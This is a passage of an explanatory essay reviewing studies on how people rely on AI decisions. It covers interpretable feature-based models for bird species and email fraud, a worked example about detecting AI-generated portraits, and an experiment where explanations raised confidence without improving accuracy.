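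People changed 33 percent of the features that the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. They were also more accurate when they changed at least one feature (88 percent) than when they changed none (79 percent). But about a third of the people who could change features never did. Bogani and colleagues found that changeable features gave significantly higher accuracy than the label alone only after excluding these people (p = 0.049). This exclusion favours the group with changeable features, because it removes people who may have been less engaged from that group only. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference in their other experiment.

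Among people who couldn't change the features, those who saw more mistakes in the boxes tended to reject correct labels more often. People who could change the features showed no such pattern, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042). This analysis was exploratory, and each bird had at most two mistakes.

Bogani and colleagues don't report separately what people did when the features were right and the label was wrong. This could hardly happen with the sparrows, because three features count towards each species, so if all six boxes are right, they all support the right label. When given the correct features, the part of the model that turns features into labels made no mistakes on 59 test images. This was easier because the dataset lists the same features for every bird of a species. If a bird lacked its species' typical features, the model could detect its features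 correctly and still give the wrong label.

However, a wrong sparrow label could come with a partly correct explanation, for example if the model correctly detected a striped chest but missed the white throat and the crest. The published results don't show whether people used the striped chest as evidence in such cases.

The other experiment, on whether emails were fraudulent, is a better test of what happens when the features are right. The email model used features such as time pressure and requests for a reply. It labelled about 93 percent of the test emails correctly when given the correct features, hardly more than the 92.3 percent it labelled correctly using the features it detected itself. Most of its wrong labels would therefore remain even if someone corrected every feature. This may be why people were no more accurate when they changed features than when they didn't (82 and 83 percent).

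Seeing the email features helped people resist wrong labels. Their accuracy on wrongly labelled emails was 68 percent with fixed features and 55 percent with the label alone (p = 0.047). People with no AI were about as accurate as those who saw fixed features. People may have noticed that the features only weakly supported the label, or they may have reread the email with the features in mind. The evidence is limited because the researchers used only six wrongly labelled emails.

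In the invented portrait, a person could look at the forehead, find no pores and turn off the "pores" box. If missing pores double the odds of a fake, the odds become 3 × ½ × 2, or 3 to 1, and the label changes from "real" to "AI". The person doesn't have to know how much smooth cheeks should count, because the model weighs the evidence. But the same correction to the retouched wedding photograph changes a right label to a wrong one, even though the person reported the forehead accurately, because the model has no box for retouching.

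### Seeing the verdict before the explanation

Designers can also show people both the verdict and the explanation, but at different times. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students answered a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, and then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heat map.

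The explanations made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Average accuracy was 37.0 percent before any help, 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.67 percent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation, which corresponds to 33 of 98 answers at each stage. Some people may still have changed their answers, with as many switching from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The researchers have released the individual answers, so anyone can count the switches in each direction.

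The experiment also doesn't directly test whether it is better to show the explanation before the AI's answer, because nobody saw them in that order. The earlier studies that Le and colleagues describe instead varied whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing advice. Judging first reduced over-reliance in some of them, but one found no difference in accuracy, and radiologists who judged first used good advice less.

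Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will give the same answer whether "real" or the remark about the cheeks comes first. Anchoring would make people more likely to answer "fake" when the remark comes first. That would help slightly in the more informative version of the worked example, but would lead people to reject many right verdicts in the less informative one.
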